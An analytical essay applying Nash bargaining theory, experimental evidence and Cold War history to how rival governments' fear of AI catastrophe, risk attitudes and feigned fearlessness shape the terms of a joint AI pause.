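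A party that holds out to exploit the other's fear also risks its own destruction by prolonging the race. So if two self-interested governments faced the same danger, understood it equally well and valued their own survival equally, neither could profit from the other's fear. One can have the advantage only if they differ in what they believe, in how they treat risk or the future, or in whose losses they count.

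The last of these could make a very large difference. Suppose a catastrophe would kill the same proportion of people everywhere, and each rival has a tenth of the world's population. If a government that counts only its own citizens has L = 1, one that gives equal weight to everyone has L = 10. The formula then gives 0.05 of the unit to the government that cares about foreigners and 0.95 to its rival. This somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage, since a government that cared about foreign deaths would presumably also care about foreign prosperity, and so would mind less about conceding a large share to its rival.

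Governments may care about more than their own losses, but Roussel and colleagues assume that states act on self-interest, which they take to mainly concern survival, prosperity and international position. This assumption matters less for a catastrophe that would kill everyone than for a partial one. A selfish government would lose everything it has if everyone died, so its L could be enormous even if it cared nothing for people abroad. But if an engineered pandemic killed mainly people in countries with weak health systems, a selfish government with good hospitals might have a low L and an altruistic one a high L, even if they agreed on the facts.

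Roussel and colleagues' model can't represent these differences because it gives both states the same objective cost of catastrophe. They suggest that future work could let the two states hold different beliefs about it. They also argue that the perceived cost is rising, which makes a joint pause more plausible. Part of their evidence is a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Someone could be in that 43% because she had come to think extinction more likely, not worse, so the poll may show a change in p and not in L. For the argument about bargaining, it also matters whether concern is rising equally on both sides, and their evidence comes mainly from the United States and its allies.

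### Three leaders who are not afraid

Suppose a leader agrees that an AI catastrophe would be terrible but thinks the danger is mostly science fiction, and puts p at 0.01. If both sides have L = 1 and his rival puts p at 0.1, he gets 0.56 of the unit. Evidence could change his mind, and if an accident persuaded him that the risk was 10%, his share would fall to 0.50. He might also accept terms that a more callous leader would reject, such as a pause that ended as soon as agreed tests showed the systems to be safe, because he would expect it to end quickly.

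A second leader thinks that a catastrophe is quite likely but that it is not his concern. Perhaps he expects to be out of office by then, or he cares only about his place in history up to that point. His pessimism weakens his bargaining position. If he puts p at 0.5 and has L = 0, his fallback is only 0.15, because a catastrophe would also take away what he gained by winning. Against a rival who has L = 1 but thinks the risk is only 10%, he gets slightly less than half. If that rival also puts the risk at 50%, he gets 0.75. His callousness helps him most against someone who agrees with him about the danger and minds it. Evidence of greater danger would not make him more careful for anyone else's sake, but it could weaken his position by making victory less likely to last.

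The gambler accepts the same odds and the same estimate of the harm as everyone else, but he likes the bet. Of the three, only he lacks fear because of the curvature of his utility function. In the table above, raising L from 1 to 10 lowers the value of the race to him only from 0.22 to 0.19, because a convex utility function flattens out at the bottom. Once he has lost a great deal, losing more matters little to him. Under expected utility, this should give him an advantage over a risk-neutral rival. But in the theory that Volij and Winter use, when two gamblers bargain over money, the one who becomes fonder of risk ends up worse off.

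A leader's reputation for boldness is also weak evidence that he is a gambler of this kind. He may have bet heavily on elections, business deals or tariffs, where he could tolerate the worst outcome. Rausser and Simon showed that a party's terms under Nash's rule depend on its attitude to gambles that include very bad outcomes, so those bets are a poor guide to how he would bargain over an AI race.

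## When fear costs nothing or earns more

A party that fears a catastrophe makes concessions to get a deal that protects it. But if the deal itself creates the danger, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept, and Nash's rule can give it those terms. This is why the 1981 theorem can reverse in the risky agreements that Roth and Rothblum studied.

Suppose two parties are considering a project that neither would undertake alone. If they can't agree, both get zero. If they agree, there is a 90% chance that the project succeeds and they divide one unit, and a 10% chance that it fails and both lose the same amount. The first party is risk-averse, with utility function 1 − e^(−x), and the second is risk-neutral.

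| Each party's loss if the project fails | Risk-averse party's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | no deal |

Two risk-neutral parties would split the unit evenly in every row. With a loss of zero, the project can still fail, but failure leaves the parties no worse off than if they had never agreed. The risk-averse party then gets 0.44, the same as if the project were certain to succeed. Its share rises only as failure becomes worse than no deal. At a loss of about 0.84, its risk aversion makes no difference to the terms, and beyond that it gets the larger share. With a loss of 2, it would want more than the whole unit, so the project doesn't happen, although two risk-neutral parties would together gain 0.5 from it.

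Even with the larger share, the risk-averse party is no better off than a less risk-averse one would be in its place. With a loss of 1, it values its risky 0.52 of the unit the same as a certain 0.22. A risk-neutral party would value an even split of the same project at 0.35.

This advantage also depends on both parties having to bear the risk. If they can divide the risk as well as the gain, the less risk-averse party will take on more of the risk. Li and colleagues point out that a risk-neutral bargainer would take on all of it. The other party's share would then be safe, and greater risk aversion would again worsen that party's terms. As an example from insurance, Li and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Kihlstrom and Roth that a risk-neutral insurer always gains when the client it is bargaining with becomes more risk averse, and they extend it to risk-averse insurers.

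Governments could insure each other against some dangers of an AI project. One might promise to cover the losses if a jointly built system escaped and damaged the other's banks or power grid. But no government could insure another against human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. So Roth and Rothblum's exception is most likely to apply to the worst catastrophes.

### The share when a deal leaves some danger

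Fear of a catastrophe can have the same effect without any risk aversion. The share formula for two risk-neutral parties in a race assumed that a deal would remove the danger completely. Now suppose that a residual risk, q, remains after the deal, and that a catastrophe would destroy the parties' shares as well as causing the loss L. Signing the deal gives the first party (1 − q)x − qL₁ on average, while the race would give it (1 − p)w − pL₁. Its gain from signing is the difference between the two:

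(1 − q)x + (p − q)L₁ − (1 − p)w.

The second party's gain is the same, with 1 − x in place of x and L₂ in place of L₁. Because both parties are risk-neutral and have the same q, Nash's rule makes their gains equal. If w is also the same for both, it cancels out, which leaves

x = 1/2 − (p − q)(L₁ − L₂)/(2(1 − q)).

Signing changes the probability of a catastrophe from p to q, which is worth (p − q)L to a party. If the deal reduces the danger, the party with the larger L benefits more and hands over half of the extra benefit. If the deal increases the danger, that party suffers more from signing, and its rival compensates it for half of the extra harm. The formula divides by 1 − q because the parties enjoy their shares only if no catastrophe happens.

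The next table gives the first party's share when its rival doesn't care about a catastrophe. If w is below 0.2, both parties gain by signing in every case.

| Race risk, p | Residual risk, q | Share if L₁ = 1 | Share if L₁ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

When the two risks are equal, the first party's fear has no effect on the terms, however great the fear is.

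As with risk aversion, fear does not make the fearful party better off. Suppose that p = 0, q = 0.1 and failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each side. Two fearless parties would gain 0.45 each from signing. If one of them has L = 1, they gain 0.40 each, so its fear reduces both gains equally. If the two parties' losses add up to more than 9, any division of the unit leaves at least one of them worse off than having no deal.

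### Deals that reduce the danger and deals that add to it

A joint slowdown by rivals who would otherwise race reduces the danger, so the more fearful rival makes concessions to get it. It concedes less if the slowdown is less effective. A treaty with weak inspections might cut the risk only from 10% to 5%, and with L = 1 the fearful party would then give up about 0.03 of the unit instead of 0.05. The fearful party is still better off with strong inspections, because it keeps half the benefit of any reduction in the danger.

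Two parties add to the danger when they develop something together that neither would build alone. Two companies might pool their chips and data to train a model that neither could train by itself, or a government might invite an ally to join a military AI programme that the government would otherwise drop. The fearful party in such talks can avoid the added danger by refusing, so its partner has to offer enough to make joining worthwhile.

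Whether fear weakens a state's bargaining position over a project depends on what would happen without the project. Suppose two states that are already racing consider merging their programmes. If the merged programme would be safer than the race, the more fearful state gets worse terms, because it is more eager to avoid the race. Two states that had never planned to race might build exactly the same system together, but fear would not put either of them at that disadvantage.

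Talks about ending a pause would differ from talks about starting one in the same way. Before a pause, the fallback if talks fail is the race, so the fearful side has to offer something to stop it. During a pause that neither side can lift without the other's consent, the fallback is safety, so a rival that wants to resume development has to offer the fearful side something. If either side could leave the pause on its own, the fallback would again be the race, and the fearful side would again be at a disadvantage.

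Two parties may also disagree about which kind of deal they are discussing. Suppose both have L = 1, put the race risk at 10% and value a race that ends well at 0.3. One believes a pause would remove the danger, while the other believes it would only give a careless third country time to catch up, leaving the risk at 10%. Under Nash's rule, the sceptic gets 0.565 of the unit and the believer 0.435. A party can therefore get better terms by doubting that a pause would reduce the risk, even if it fears the race as much as the other does.

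### A theory in which risk aversion has no price

Volij and Winter replaced expected utility with the dual theory of choice under risk, which Menahem Yaari published in 1987. In this theory, a party values money in proportion to its amount but distorts probabilities. A risk-averse party gives too little weight to its chance of doing well. For example, it might square the probability, and so value a coin toss for the whole unit at only 0.25.

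Two such parties gain nothing from lotteries, because some certain division is always at least as good for both. Each values a certain share at face value, however risk averse it is. So Nash's rule splits the unit evenly, and making one party more risk averse does not change the split.

If both parties enjoy gambling, they agree on a lottery for the whole unit and bargain over the odds. Suppose each treats a probability as its square root, so that a 25% chance feels like 50%. They agree on a coin toss. If the first party then becomes even fonder of gambling and treats a probability as its fourth root, its chance of winning falls to one third. Being bolder hurts it, which is the reverse of the usual result. Volij and Winter also cite a 1993 article in which Zvi Safra and Itzhak Zilcha studied a wider family of alternatives to expected utility and found that risk aversion could help or harm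 a bargainer.

If these results applied to AI talks, risk aversion would be much less of a disadvantage. But Volij and Winter also show that the disadvantage returns when talks might break down. They draw on a 1986 article by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, which distinguished impatience from the risk that a refusal will end the talks for good.

Under expected utility, impatience and the risk of breakdown lead to the same bargaining game, but under Yaari's theory they lead to different ones. If delay is the only drawback of refusing, a party's risk aversion doesn't matter, because nothing in the talks is uncertain. If a refusal might end the talks, risk aversion does matter. Suppose the talks have a 90% chance of surviving each refusal. A party that squares probabilities treats 90% as 81%, so it will accept 0.81 now instead of 1 in the next round. It behaves like an expected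 utility maximiser with square-root utility, and as the chance of breakdown shrinks towards zero, its share against a risk-neutral opponent approaches one third.

If an AI race continues during the talks, each refusal prolongs the period in which a catastrophe could happen. This is much more like a risk that the talks break down than like impatience, because a catastrophe would do more than delay the deal.

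The equal split in Volij and Winter's model also assumes that both parties are certain to get nothing if they fail to agree. A race is itself a gamble, and a party that distorts probabilities will undervalue it. In the earlier race, with w = 0.3, p = 0.1 and L = 1, a risk-neutral party values racing at 0.17. A party that squares the 90% chance of a good ending values it at only 0.05, and against a risk-neutral rival its share of the gain drops to 0.44. So risk aversion, which is harmless in this theory when the parties divide money, can still hurt a party when no deal means a race.

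The risk of breakdown also limits how much a bold party can demand. In a bargaining model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, being tough increases a party's share but also the chance that the talks collapse. The party with the larger share loses more from a collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. A fearless government that had already secured 90% of the gain would be risking that 90% to get the remaining 10%.

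### Which gambles count

The theorem is also fragile under expected utility. Rausser and Simon found that a party can gain by becoming more risk averse about everything except the worst outcomes. For any bargainer, some change of this kind brings a gain against every opponent, under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

A party that is desperate for an agreement and hardly cares what it contains might get 90% of its possible utility from the first tenth of the unit and the last 10%, at an even rate, from the rest. This party is risk-neutral about gambles over shares above a tenth, while a party with square-root utility is risk averse about all of them. But against a risk-neutral opponent, the desperate party gets 0.10 of the unit and the square-root party gets 0.33.

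At an even split, the desperate party has almost all the utility it could get. Giving up a hundredth of the unit lowers its utility by only about 0.1%, a tenth of what the square-root party would lose. Its opponent can keep asking for more until the desperate party has only the tenth of the unit it needs.

Rausser and Simon suggest two readings of their result. Economists may have put too much emphasis on the original theorem, since excluding a very small set of gambles is enough to overturn it. Or the excluded gambles may be so different from the others that economists should study them separately. The second reading seems to fit AI talks better, because breakdown would mean an unrestrained race. A government that hates gambling with its budget, currency and elections could still be a hard bargainer if it doesn't much mind the race.

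### In the laboratory

Volij and Winter say that only experiments or field data can settle which theory describes real bargainers, and that the evidence is limited and weak. Their main example is a 1988 set of experiments by Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker. Players could bargain freely over a simple class of lotteries until a strict deadline, and anyone without an agreement by then got a fixed disagreement outcome. Volij and Winter read the results as mild support for the view that risk aversion is a disadvantage. They also note that the deadline made the game resemble one with a risk of breakdown, since a player who rejected an offer at the last moment might not have time for another. Expected utility and Yaari's theory make the same prediction in such games, so the experiments couldn't show which was right. According to Dickinson, risk aversion sometimes has a weak effect in such experiments,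 or a smaller one than other features of the bargaining, such as an obvious focal point.

Dickinson's own experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect's size. In each of 15 rounds, 63 pairs bargained over $2. If a pair failed to agree, both players got nothing in five of the rounds, and a computer divided the money at random in the other ten. The computer's average division was even, with a standard deviation of 15 cents in five of those ten rounds and 60 cents in the rest.

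Dickinson estimates that a seller with square-root utility would settle for about 6 cents less than a risk-neutral one, or about 3% of the money. Nash's rule predicts a loss of about 33 cents against a risk-neutral opponent when both get nothing without a deal. This comparison is slightly unfair to the theory, because the estimate also draws on rounds in which the fallback was fairly safe and risk aversion should matter less. For buyers, the effect was slightly opposite to the prediction and not statistically significant. Dickinson's models of the agreed terms explained only about 3% of the variation in them.

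The fallback had a much larger effect on whether the players agreed. When failure meant both got nothing, they failed to agree in 18% of rounds. When the computer would divide the money instead, they failed in 58% of rounds with the narrow spread and 61% with the wide one. Most of the increase came from replacing a fallback that was bad for both players with one that was tolerable on average. Dickinson emphasises the players' optimism. With the wide spread, each side expected the computer to give it about 17 cents more than it would on average, but by his estimates this difference in beliefs raised the failure rate by only three or four percentage points.

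This counts against a common idea in the study of labour disputes, that an uncertain fallback will frighten risk-averse parties into settling. Dickinson traces the idea to a 1966 article by Carl Stevens. In Dickinson's experiment, more uncertainty led to more optimism but not to more agreements. If governments respond the same way, vagueness about how an AI race would end may encourage each to imagine winning it.

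Dickinson also ran a simpler experiment with 52 pairs. One player proposed a division of $20, and the other decided in advance which proposals to accept. When a rejection left both with nothing, the average responder turned down offers of about $6.10 or less. When a rejection led to a random division that averaged about $10, that threshold rose to only about $7.40. Responders' measured risk aversion would have justified holding out for about $9, so they were willing to accept less than the theory predicts. More risk-averse responders were willing to accept less, as the theorem implies. The optimism of the first experiment disappeared, and Dickinson suspects that it came partly from that experiment's suggested bargaining ranges, which were more favourable to the player who received them.

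### Who collects the premium for risk

Roth and Rothblum's exception suggests that when an agreement exposes a party to risk, that party will be compensated for it. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2021), in *Bargaining with a residual claimant*, tested a version of this idea. In their experiment, one player received a fixed payment, and the other, the residual claimant, received whatever was left. The players negotiated the payment before they knew how much money there would be. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

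Embrey and colleagues described the design in a 2014 working paper. In the main experiment, 48 students at Maastricht University each bargained ten times, in pairs, for up to four minutes per round. The total they bargained over averaged €20 in every version, but its riskiness varied. In the safest version it was €20 for certain, and in the riskiest it was €12 or €28 with equal odds.

According to theoretical work by Lucy White, from which Embrey and colleagues took their predictions, the residual claimant should be compensated for the risk, sometimes by enough to make her better off than if there were none. Suppose both players have square-root utility. If they are dividing a certain €20, they agree that the other player will be paid €10. In the riskiest version, Nash's rule lowers that payment to €8.40, so the residual claimant expects €11.60, which leaves her exactly as well off as €10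 for certain would. A residual claimant who was more risk averse than her opponent would generally be better off with the risk than without it.

The players who received the fixed payment got less than half on average, and the riskier the total, the less they got. More risk-averse players of both kinds got worse terms, as the 1981 theorem predicts. But the residual claimants who gained most from the risk were the less risk-averse ones, contrary to White's theory. Embrey and colleagues suggest that a player who can't see how much her opponent minds the risk may offer the compensation an average person would want, which gives a less risk-averse opponent more than she needs. When the total was risky, the players with fixed payments also asked for less, conceded more and accepted offers more readily, especially if they were risk averse.

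Risk also made agreement harder, as players failed to agree in nearly 20% of the riskiest talks, compared with 4% when there was no risk. Embrey and colleagues attribute this partly to different ideas of fairness, since one side thinks half the average is fair and the other wants compensation for the risk. They mention a similar disagreement in the American National Football League, where the owners argued that the football players should share the risks of running a team. The discussion ended when the football players offered to share the profits too.

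Embrey and colleagues let residual claimants choose between two versions of the total. The claimants were usually unwilling to pick the riskier one, except when the choice was between no risk and a version in which the two players might end up with equal amounts.

An AI deal that left some danger in place might work similarly if one country were more exposed to it, perhaps because it hosted the shared data centres. In principle, the more that country feared the danger, the more compensation it would get for bearing it. But if countries bargained like these students, a less fearful country might get as much as a fearful one, or more, because its partner would base the compensation on how much the average country fears the danger.

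Other experiments also cast doubt on whether people bargain as Nash's rule predicts. Bone (2006) had pairs choose from three alternatives: one that favoured the first player, one that favoured the second, and a reasonable-looking compromise that Nash's axioms rule out. They chose the compromise fairly often. If governments are similarly drawn to a compromise that looks fair, a fearful government may lose less than the theorem predicts.

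*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* describes an experiment in which some players were made overconfident by an easy quiz before bargaining. They felt entitled to a larger share whatever the size of the gain. When the gain was small, they were reluctant to concede and often failed to agree. When it was large, they started further apart but conceded until they had a deal. Shared fear of a race increases the gain from stopping it, so overconfident governments may find it easier to agree when both are frightened.

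### From a few dollars to a treaty

These small stakes raise a problem for expected utility theory itself. In Dickinson's lottery test, the riskier options paid $7.70 or $0.20. Someone with square-root utility and $10,000 in total wealth would pay less than a tenth of a cent to avoid a fair bet between those two amounts, because the bet would hardly change her wealth. If people are noticeably risk averse about a few dollars, they must be judging each bet on its own, or disliking losses or uncertainty for some other reason. It would be a mistake to apply the utility curvature measured in the laboratory to a country's entire future.

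Larger stakes might well make the effect stronger. In *Deal or no Deal?*, Brooks, Faff and colleagues studied contestants on the Australian version of the television game show, who could win large sums. The contestants generally became more risk averse as the stakes rose, though they differed widely even at very high stakes. This suggests that laboratory experiments may underestimate how much risk aversion matters in an important negotiation, and that two leaders facing the same enormous stakes could differ considerably in their attitudes to risk, as the theorem requires.

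A game show is still a poor model of an AI race, because its contestants can't lose anything they brought with them. In the laboratory, too, the worst result was almost always earning nothing in a round. Rausser and Simon argue that the terms of a deal depend mainly on how the parties feel about the very worst outcomes, and for governments these would be far worse than anything an experimenter could impose on students. Someone who dislikes gambling over $7.70 might not be the person most afraid of a catastrophe.

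Governments differ from students in more than the size of the stakes. The students bargained anonymously for their own money, and each faced one opponent for about an hour. Government negotiators act on instructions, consult experts and expect to meet the other side again. Expert advice could reduce the optimism that Dickinson found, though advisers who want to please a leader could make it worse. A leader who would lose office over a bad treaty, but would share a catastrophe with everyone else, might fear signing a treaty more than racing.

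The direction of the laboratory results is easier to apply to AI negotiations than their size. Risk aversion tended to worsen a player's terms, but by less than the theorem predicts in the one case that allows a comparison. Changing the fallback strongly affected whether people agreed at all, and that finding doesn't depend on any theory of curvature. In talks about AI, it is therefore more useful to ask what each government thinks the race would do to it than how averse it is to risk.

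## Pretending not to be afraid

Fear can worsen a party's terms only if the other side knows about it. Nash's theory assumes this knowledge, but a real government knows its own fears better than its rival does. It could therefore try to hide its fear at the talks without changing its safety decisions.

### The distortion game

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed bargaining over a unit when the parties can lie about their attitude to risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, calls this a distortion game. Each party reports a utility function, true or false, and Nash's rule then divides the unit as if both reports were honest. The parties may report only concave functions, so they can claim to be risk-neutral but cannot claim to enjoy gambling.

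Suppose that both parties really have square-root utility. The table shows the first party's share.

| First party's report | Rival reports honestly | Rival claims to be risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claims to be risk-neutral | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Claiming to be risk-neutral is better for the first party in both columns, and against any other report the rival might make. By the 1981 theorem, a party gets more the less risk-averse it appears, and a straight line is the least risk-averse function the game allows. Claiming to be risk-neutral is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other party does.

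Nash's rule always gives a party at least half of the utility it reports for getting the whole unit, a property Joel Sobel used in his work on distortion games. A party that claims to be risk-neutral is therefore guaranteed half the unit, while one that honestly reports square-root utility is guaranteed only a quarter, because √0.25 is 0.5. When both parties pretend to be risk-neutral, each gets exactly half.

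If both parties pretend not to be afraid, they get the same terms as if both had been honest. The pretence leaves them no worse off, unless people at home start to believe it or it makes the talks fail. The game otherwise resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

Pretending to be less afraid helps the more risk-averse party. In an example from Gómez, honest reports would give a risk-averse party 1/3 and its risk-neutral rival 2/3. If both can lie, each gets 1/2, because the risk-neutral party isn't allowed to claim to be less risk-averse than it already is. So if governments could lie freely and their rivals took them at their word, risk aversion would no longer be a bargaining disadvantage, and no government would need to become less afraid to bargain well.

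### Several things to divide

AI negotiators would be dividing several things at once, such as chips and access to markets. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that if everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles, each party still does best to report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking. If the rankings are private too, a party can also lie about what it wants, and no single report is best against every rival.

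*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that lying can still lead to a fair division. Imagine a market in which both parties have the same income and neither can buy more of a good than exists. Any division this market could produce is also a Nash equilibrium of the distortion game, meaning that neither party could do better by changing only its own report. The paper proves this for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

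For example, suppose two governments are dividing one unit of chips and one unit of market access. The first values chips three times as much as market access, and the second has the opposite preference. With equal incomes and equal prices, the first would buy all the chips and the second all the market access. In the distortion game, they can reach this division if each claims to value the two goods equally. Every division that gives each party one unit in total is then tied under Nash's rule, so each government can ask for the mix it secretly prefers. The first asks for all the chips and the second for all the market access, and these requests are compatible.

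This is only one possible outcome. Kıbrıs warns that after manipulation the parties may end up with a division that is worse for both than another they could have had.

### Claiming to enjoy the gamble

The distortion game is harmless because nobody can claim to be bolder than risk-neutral. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie should respect this limit. When he removes it, there is no longer a dominant strategy, and many different divisions become possible.

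In Gómez's version, if the two reports don't form an ordinary bargaining problem, a coin toss decides who gets the whole unit. To a party with square-root utility, this toss is worth the same as a guaranteed quarter of the unit, so any division that gives two such parties at least a quarter each can be an equilibrium.

The advantage then goes to whoever makes a credible claim first. The first party might claim to like gambling so much that it would give up the coin toss only for a certain three-quarters of the unit. If the second party is sure that the first will stick to this claim, its best reply is a report that leaves it with a quarter. But if both make the same claim, neither can bring about a deal by changing only its own report, and a coin toss settles the outcome. Each then has a gamble that it values at a quarter of the unit, when honest reports would have given each of them half.

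Exaggeration can also make talks fail when the claims concern the race itself. Suppose two risk-neutral governments each think a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, with a loss L of 10, and value a race that ends well at 0.3. Each then values racing at −0.73. If one convinces the other that its own L is 0, its fallback appears to be 0.27, and it gets the whole unit. If both succeed in pretending this, they split the unit evenly.

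Now suppose that each also boasts that it would probably win, and claims to value a race that ends well at 0.6. Their claimed fallbacks are then 0.54 each, which add up to more than the one unit they have to divide. If they believe each other, the talks will fail even though both dread the race.

### Why a rival might not believe it

The rule in the distortion game treats every report as true, but a rival government would not. Frightened and fearless governments both gain by claiming to be fearless, so the claim is not evidence that a government is fearless. A rival that thought there was a 20% chance that a government was unafraid should still think so after hearing a defiant speech.

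A more convincing signal would be an action that only a fearless government would take. Suppose a government would get 0.50 of the unit if its rival knew it had L = 1, and 0.55 if the rival thought it had L = 0. To convince its rival that it is unafraid, it could remove the safeguards from a large training run during the talks, which might cause a catastrophe before any deal is signed.

If the government has L = 1, this is worth doing only if the added risk is below about 3%. If it has L = 0, the act is worth doing up to a risk of about 9%, because all it can lose is its share of the deal. Taking a 5% risk would therefore be good evidence that the government is fearless, but taking a 2% risk would not be, because a frightened government would be willing to take it too.

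In this example, a convincing signal is too dangerous for a frightened government to send. If it removed its safeguards anyway, it would no longer be merely pretending, because it would have exposed everyone to a real danger.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that much of Cold War diplomacy worked through such dangers. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) quotes his description of brinkmanship as "a competition in risk-taking". One party deliberately risks a disaster it doesn't want by starting something that might get out of hand, such as a military confrontation, and the other has to decide whether to give way before it does.

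Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued in a 1959 lecture on the political uses of madness that a threat that would also be disastrous for the party making it is hard to believe if that party seems sensible, but easier to believe if it seems mad. His main example was Hitler.

A party can also make a threat credible by making it hard to back down. Hwang gives the example of a union whose leader says in every meeting that she has no authority to accept less than $10 an hour, and whose members refuse to negotiate directly. If she later announces that the limit is $9, the employer will doubt that there was ever a real limit. In Hwang's model, a party that sets such a precondition and sticks to it can do better than one that listens to every offer, if the other side can probably meet the precondition.

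This kind of commitment doesn't require anyone to look unafraid. A government could say that its legislature will reject any treaty that doesn't allow it a certain number of chips, and still admit that it finds the race terrifying.

Unlike looking committed, looking fearless can also make a leader's promises less believable. The political scientist Roseanne McManus argued in 2019 that a reputation for madness is most useful when it concerns a single issue and the leader otherwise seems rational. A leader who seems reckless about everything may be able to make frightening threats, but the other side will doubt his promise to hold back if it gives in.

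The same doubt could undo the gains from feigning indifference in talks on AI. A government that didn't mind a catastrophe would have little reason to keep to a pause when nobody was looking. The more cheating both sides expect, the less danger they expect a deal to remove, and the less the fearful rival will concede to get one. If they expect a deal to remove none of the danger, the pretence gains nothing.

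### Two stubborn parties

A reputation for toughness takes time to build, and two parties may try to build one at once. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, 2000) models this situation. Each party has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it has a fixed demand and will never accept less. A rational party can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and refusing to move. The longer it holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate.

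Suppose two risk-neutral rivals each demand 2/3 of the unit, and each year of deadlock carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. A party that concedes gets 1/3, and its rival gets 2/3. For both to be willing to keep waiting, each has to concede at a rate of about 10% a year. A party would concede at once if its rival conceded more slowly than this, and would never concede if its rival conceded faster.

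Each year the deadlock is about twice as likely to end in a concession as in a catastrophe, so the chance that the catastrophe comes first is roughly one in three. On average, each party gets 1/3 of the unit, the same as if it had given in on the first day, and a third of the deal's value is lost.

If both parties also lose 1 in a catastrophe, waiting is worse for them, so they give in sooner. Each then concedes at a rate of about 40% a year, and the chance that a catastrophe happens before either gives in falls to about 11%. Shared fear makes the deadlock shorter and safer as long as both parties feel it, even if they don't show it.

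In Abreu and Gul's model, however, delay disappears as the chance that anyone is truly obstinate approaches zero. This is because one party then gives in at the start with near certainty unless the two are evenly matched, and rational parties choose their demands with this in mind. So the danger of a long deadlock is greatest when the parties have good reason to think that a rival might really be immovable, and a government that works hard at seeming fanatical helps to create that suspicion.

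Other models have similar results. Hwang cites a 2000 paper by Calabuig and Olcina, in which a firm and a union both try to seem stubborn, leading to strikes. Hwang also cites a 2015 paper by Acharya and Grillo, in which a rational state may build a reputation for being crazy, which can lead to a limited war.

### Why giving in is so costly

Hwang's own model explains why threats often fail even when both sides are rational. In each of an endless series of rounds, a proposer makes an offer and a vetoer accepts or refuses it. If the vetoer refuses, both get nothing for that round. The proposer doesn't know the lowest offer the vetoer would accept, and the vetoer doesn't know how much the proposer can afford. Hwang treats an opening offer that only the weakest kind of vetoer would accept as brinkmanship, because it risks a refusal that hurts both sides.

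If a weak vetoer accepts this offer, the proposer learns that she is weak, and every later offer drops to the least she will accept. So she won't accept the opening offer unless it makes up for the better offers she might have received later.

Suppose that a weak vetoer would accept 10 in a single round, the toughest kind would insist on 50, and there is a 20% chance that the proposer can afford to pay 50. The opening offer has to be at least 22 if the vetoer values each round at 60% of the one before, and at least 82 if she values each round at 90% of the one before. An offer of 82 is more than the 50 that would satisfy even the toughest vetoer, so the threat is pointless in that case. Patient opponents who expect to bargain many more times are therefore the hardest to intimidate.

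Hwang also finds that a proposer tries brinkmanship only if he likes risk enough. In a numerical example, a risk-neutral proposer makes safe offers and only a distinctly risk-loving one gambles. The vetoer knows the proposer's attitude to risk, so the result concerns real boldness, not pretence. Even a risk-loving proposer's gamble fails if the vetoer turns out to be the medium or tough type.

Hwang gives two examples. North Korea often uses brinkmanship and remains one of the world's most isolated countries, and most fights over the American debt limit end with a deal that changes little. These examples don't test whether brinkmanship works, since nobody knows what terms the same parties would have got without threats. Brinkmanship also has some support in theory. In a 2008 model by Schwarz and Sonin, which Hwang summarises, a potential aggressor gains a great deal of bargaining power if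 it can threaten a chance of war instead of certain war.

### Mao and the atomic bomb

In November 1957, Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He said that the survivors would live in a socialist world and that the population would recover. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and the United States had threatened to use them against it.

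The remarks alarmed some of his allies. A month before the speech, the Soviet Union had agreed to help China build a bomb and to supply a sample weapon. In June 1959 it told China that it would not deliver the sample. Mao's apparent calm about nuclear war probably contributed to this decision, but it was not the only cause. The two governments were already quarrelling over ideology and military cooperation, China had started a crisis with the United States by shelling islands held by Taiwan in 1958, and the Soviet Union was negotiating with the West over a ban on nuclear tests. China built its own bomb and tested it in 1964.

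Historians disagree about whether Mao was pretending. A country without a bomb has a reason to say that bombs don't frighten it, and Mao had approved China's nuclear programme in 1955, which suggests that he took the weapons seriously. But he had made similar remarks to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in 1954, and they fit his long-held view that people matter more than weapons in war.

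His allies had to allow for the possibility that he meant it. A government that seemed not to fear an AI catastrophe might have the same trouble with its allies, who would have to decide whether to sell it chips or share their most capable models with it.

### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon's attempt to look dangerous is much better documented. He learned the idea as vice-president to Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that he had ended the Korean War by warning China, through Nehru, that he might use nuclear weapons. *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* (Burr and Kimball, 2015) reports that when Eisenhower repeated this story to President Johnson in 1965, State Department officials searched their files and found no document confirming such a specific warning. Burr and Kimball think that other considerations mattered far more to Mao's decision to make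 peace. Nixon may have based his strategy on a threat that did little to end the war.

In 1969, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted North Vietnam to accept American terms for ending the Vietnam War, and wanted the Soviet Union to press it to do so. The navy practised laying mines to make North Vietnam expect a blockade, but this had no effect. Nixon then privately warned that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no progress by 1 November. His staff planned a bombing and mining campaign, and a paper from September included nuclear strikes on mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. Nixon cancelled the campaign in October, partly because of the anti-war protests planned for that autumn, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

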